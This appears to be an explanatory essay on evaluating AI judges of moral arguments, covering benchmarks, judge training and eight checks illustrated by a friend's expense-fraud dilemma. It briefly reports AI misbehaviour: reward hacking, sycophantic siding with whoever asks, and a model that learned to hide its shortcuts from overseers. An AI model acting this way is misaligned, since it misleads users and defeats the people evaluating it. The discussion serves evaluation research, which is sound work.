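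By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. A model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. According to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the results, the highest realistic score is about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy. The best models still scored well below that, but Cooper and colleagues expected them to start approaching it in about a year.

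Researchers can also train a judge on expert ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. Among critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the model, before training, gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by models but only 10% of those written by humans. One explanation is that it gave high scores for a fluent, confident style rather than for quality. The researchers had also chosen some of the model-written critiques because other judges overrated them, which would exaggerate the difference.

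After training on a few hundred rated critiques, Qwen gave none of the bad ones such high scores. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so Qwen had not just memorised the examples' wording. It could still be relying on cues that survive rewording, such as which objections people commonly make. The researchers did not use the judge's scores to train a policy in this experiment, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem when somebody does.

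### When experts are the only standard

A judge of moral arguments also has to compare whole proposals, each with several strengths and weaknesses. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research. Like moral arguments, these proposals have no answer key, in their case because nobody knows in advance which projects will be valuable.

Researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Some disagreements arose only because someone had misread a proposal. Before the discussions, another researcher would agree with a preference an estimated 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs and an estimated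 agreement of 77%.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, choosing the experts' favourite in 60% of these 92 pairs. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even this result is at the edge of what chance could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agentic work. There are too few pairs to show reliably which models judge proposals better.

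The experts' verdicts may not be a very good standard either. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the experts had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. An expert who reads a moral argument quickly may reward it for seeming familiar, and a model trained on those ratings would learn to do the same.

### Eight checks

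A developer can check a judge's first verdict by examining the argument, the model that wrote it or the judge. The table lists eight ways to do this.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the arguments | A verdict that depends on position | A stable preference for the worse argument |
| Retell the case from the other party's side | Advice that favours whoever asks | A steady preference for the wrong party |
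| Plant a false premise | A model or judge that accepts what it reads | Assumptions that nobody thought to test |
| Restate the argument in plain words | Hidden premises and appeal that came from style | A gap that the person or model restating it also overlooks |
| Argue the opposite conclusion equally well | Conviction that came from skill alone | Which side is right when both have good reasons |
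| Use a judge that took no part in training | Tricks that work on only one judge | Weaknesses that judges share |
| Score against an expert rubric | Important points that the argument leaves out | Poor weighing of the points it includes |
| Observe conduct | A difference between stated reasons and actions | Poor judgment where people disagree about what good conduct is |

Two invented answers to the question about the friend's false expense claims show how the checks work. The first is plain:

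> I would give your friend a week to repay the money and own up, and report him if he doesn't. Your promise is a reason to let him come forward first, but not to stay silent for good, because colleagues may lose out or come under suspicion. If either has already happened, I wouldn't wait.

The second is more eloquent:

> He came to you at the lowest point of his life because he believed you would stand by him, and you must do that now. The company will never feel the loss, but he would lose his job, his home and his trust in you. A promise that ends when it becomes hard to keep was never a promise. You should say nothing.

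The eloquent answer depends on an unstated premise, that silence harms only the company. The plain answer may still be wrong, but the user can see which premises it depends on.

### Changing the presentation

Reversing the order of the answers probably won't show which is better, because a judge that favors the eloquent one may choose it both times. If the verdict changes, the developer learns only that the judge had no consistent preference.

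Restating the answers in plain words is more useful. The plain answer barely changes, while the eloquent one becomes a list of three reasons: the friend trusted the user, reporting him would hurt him badly, and the company won't notice the loss. These reasons don't yet show that the user should say nothing, because somebody else might be paying for the fraud. The argument needs the further premise that nobody else is, and once that is written down, the user can ask whether it is true.

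This check depends on an accurate restatement. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list the claims that make up a philosophical argument. They scored only about 0.5 at best, though the evaluation was preliminary and the researchers suspected that the task's format might have lowered the scores. A model might repair the argument without saying so, for example by adding that nobody else has come under suspicion. A restatement can also remove too much. The friend's desperation is part of the case, so leaving it out would be unfair to the eloquent answer.

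The developer could retell the case from the other side by having an accounts clerk ask the model whether a colleague who knows about the fraud is right to keep quiet. Both versions must contain the same facts, because a different verdict may be justified if, for example, only the clerk's version mentions that her manager suspects her. The plain advice suits both versions with little change. A model that tells the user to keep quiet but tells the clerk that her colleague's silence is a betrayal is siding with whoever asks, as the models in the ELEPHANT tests often did.

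### Changing the content

The eloquent answer repeats as fact the user's doubtful claim that the company will never miss the money. For a test with a definite result, the developer could attach the staff handbook and have the user misquote it, for instance by saying that it treats sums under $5,000 as a private matter. A model that bases its advice on the misquotation fails, whatever it recommends. To test the judge, the developer can insert the false claim into one of the answers and check whether that answer's score falls.

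The developer could also ask for an equally eloquent case for reporting the friend today. It might begin by claiming that when the friend confided in the user, he was recruiting an accomplice. If the judge finds this as convincing as the case for silence, both arguments probably owe much of their persuasiveness to the writing. That doesn't prove either argument is bad, because in a real dilemma there should be some good reasons on both sides. If the judge prefers one argument, that doesn't prove it is sound either, since in the debates run by Carro and colleagues a model judge tended to prefer arguments that went against the debater's own view.

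### Changing the judge

A judge that wasn't used in training can expose tricks that work only on the training judge. It might not help with moral arguments, because many judges could rate a stirring appeal to loyalty highly, and people tend to favor advice that takes their side. Freezing the training judge doesn't solve this problem, because its standard can be bad even if it stays fixed.

An expert rubric does separate the two answers. The example below uses MoReBench's scoring rule, which also gives an answer credit for avoiding a fault.

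| Criterion | Weight | Plain answer | Eloquent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers who else may bear the cost of silence | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Considers what the promise requires | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Considers letting the friend own up first | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Considers the friend's hardship | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| States as fact something the user can't know | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The plain answer earns 9 of 10 points and the eloquent one earns 3. But if the eloquent answer added that colleagues might suffer a little and that friendship matters more, it would earn 6 points with the same conclusion and no better reason for it. To detect this, the experts would also have to rate how well the answer supports its claim that friendship matters more, much as Cooper and colleagues' raters judged strength separately from correctness.

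### Watching what the model does

A developer can use conduct to compare two policies, one trained to write like the plain answer and one like the eloquent answer. Two policies are needed because observing conduct can't distinguish between texts written by the same model. The developer could have each policy process expense claims, including false receipts from an employee who is behind on the rent. A policy that approves the receipts because of the employee's hardship is acting on the eloquent answer's hidden premise. Rejecting them shows that a policy can recognise fraud, but not that it can work out what a promise of secrecy requires.

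All of these checks become less useful if the developer uses them as rewards. A policy rewarded for arguments that survive restatement may learn to write arguments with hidden premises that the restating model misses, as the model in Google's accidental training run learned not to mention its shortcuts. The developer should therefore keep some checks out of training and use them only for measurement, as Kenton and colleagues did with their answer key.

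Suppose a third answer includes the premises that colleagues may suffer and that the user doesn't know how much, but its conclusion is that a promise to a close friend still comes first. All its premises are explicit, the argument still holds when restated, and the verdict is the same for the clerk as for the user. A judge using a rubric could give it nearly full marks. It differs from the plain answer only in how much weight a promise has against harm to other people. A judge has to make a moral judgment to choose between them, and can check that judgment only against other moral judgments.
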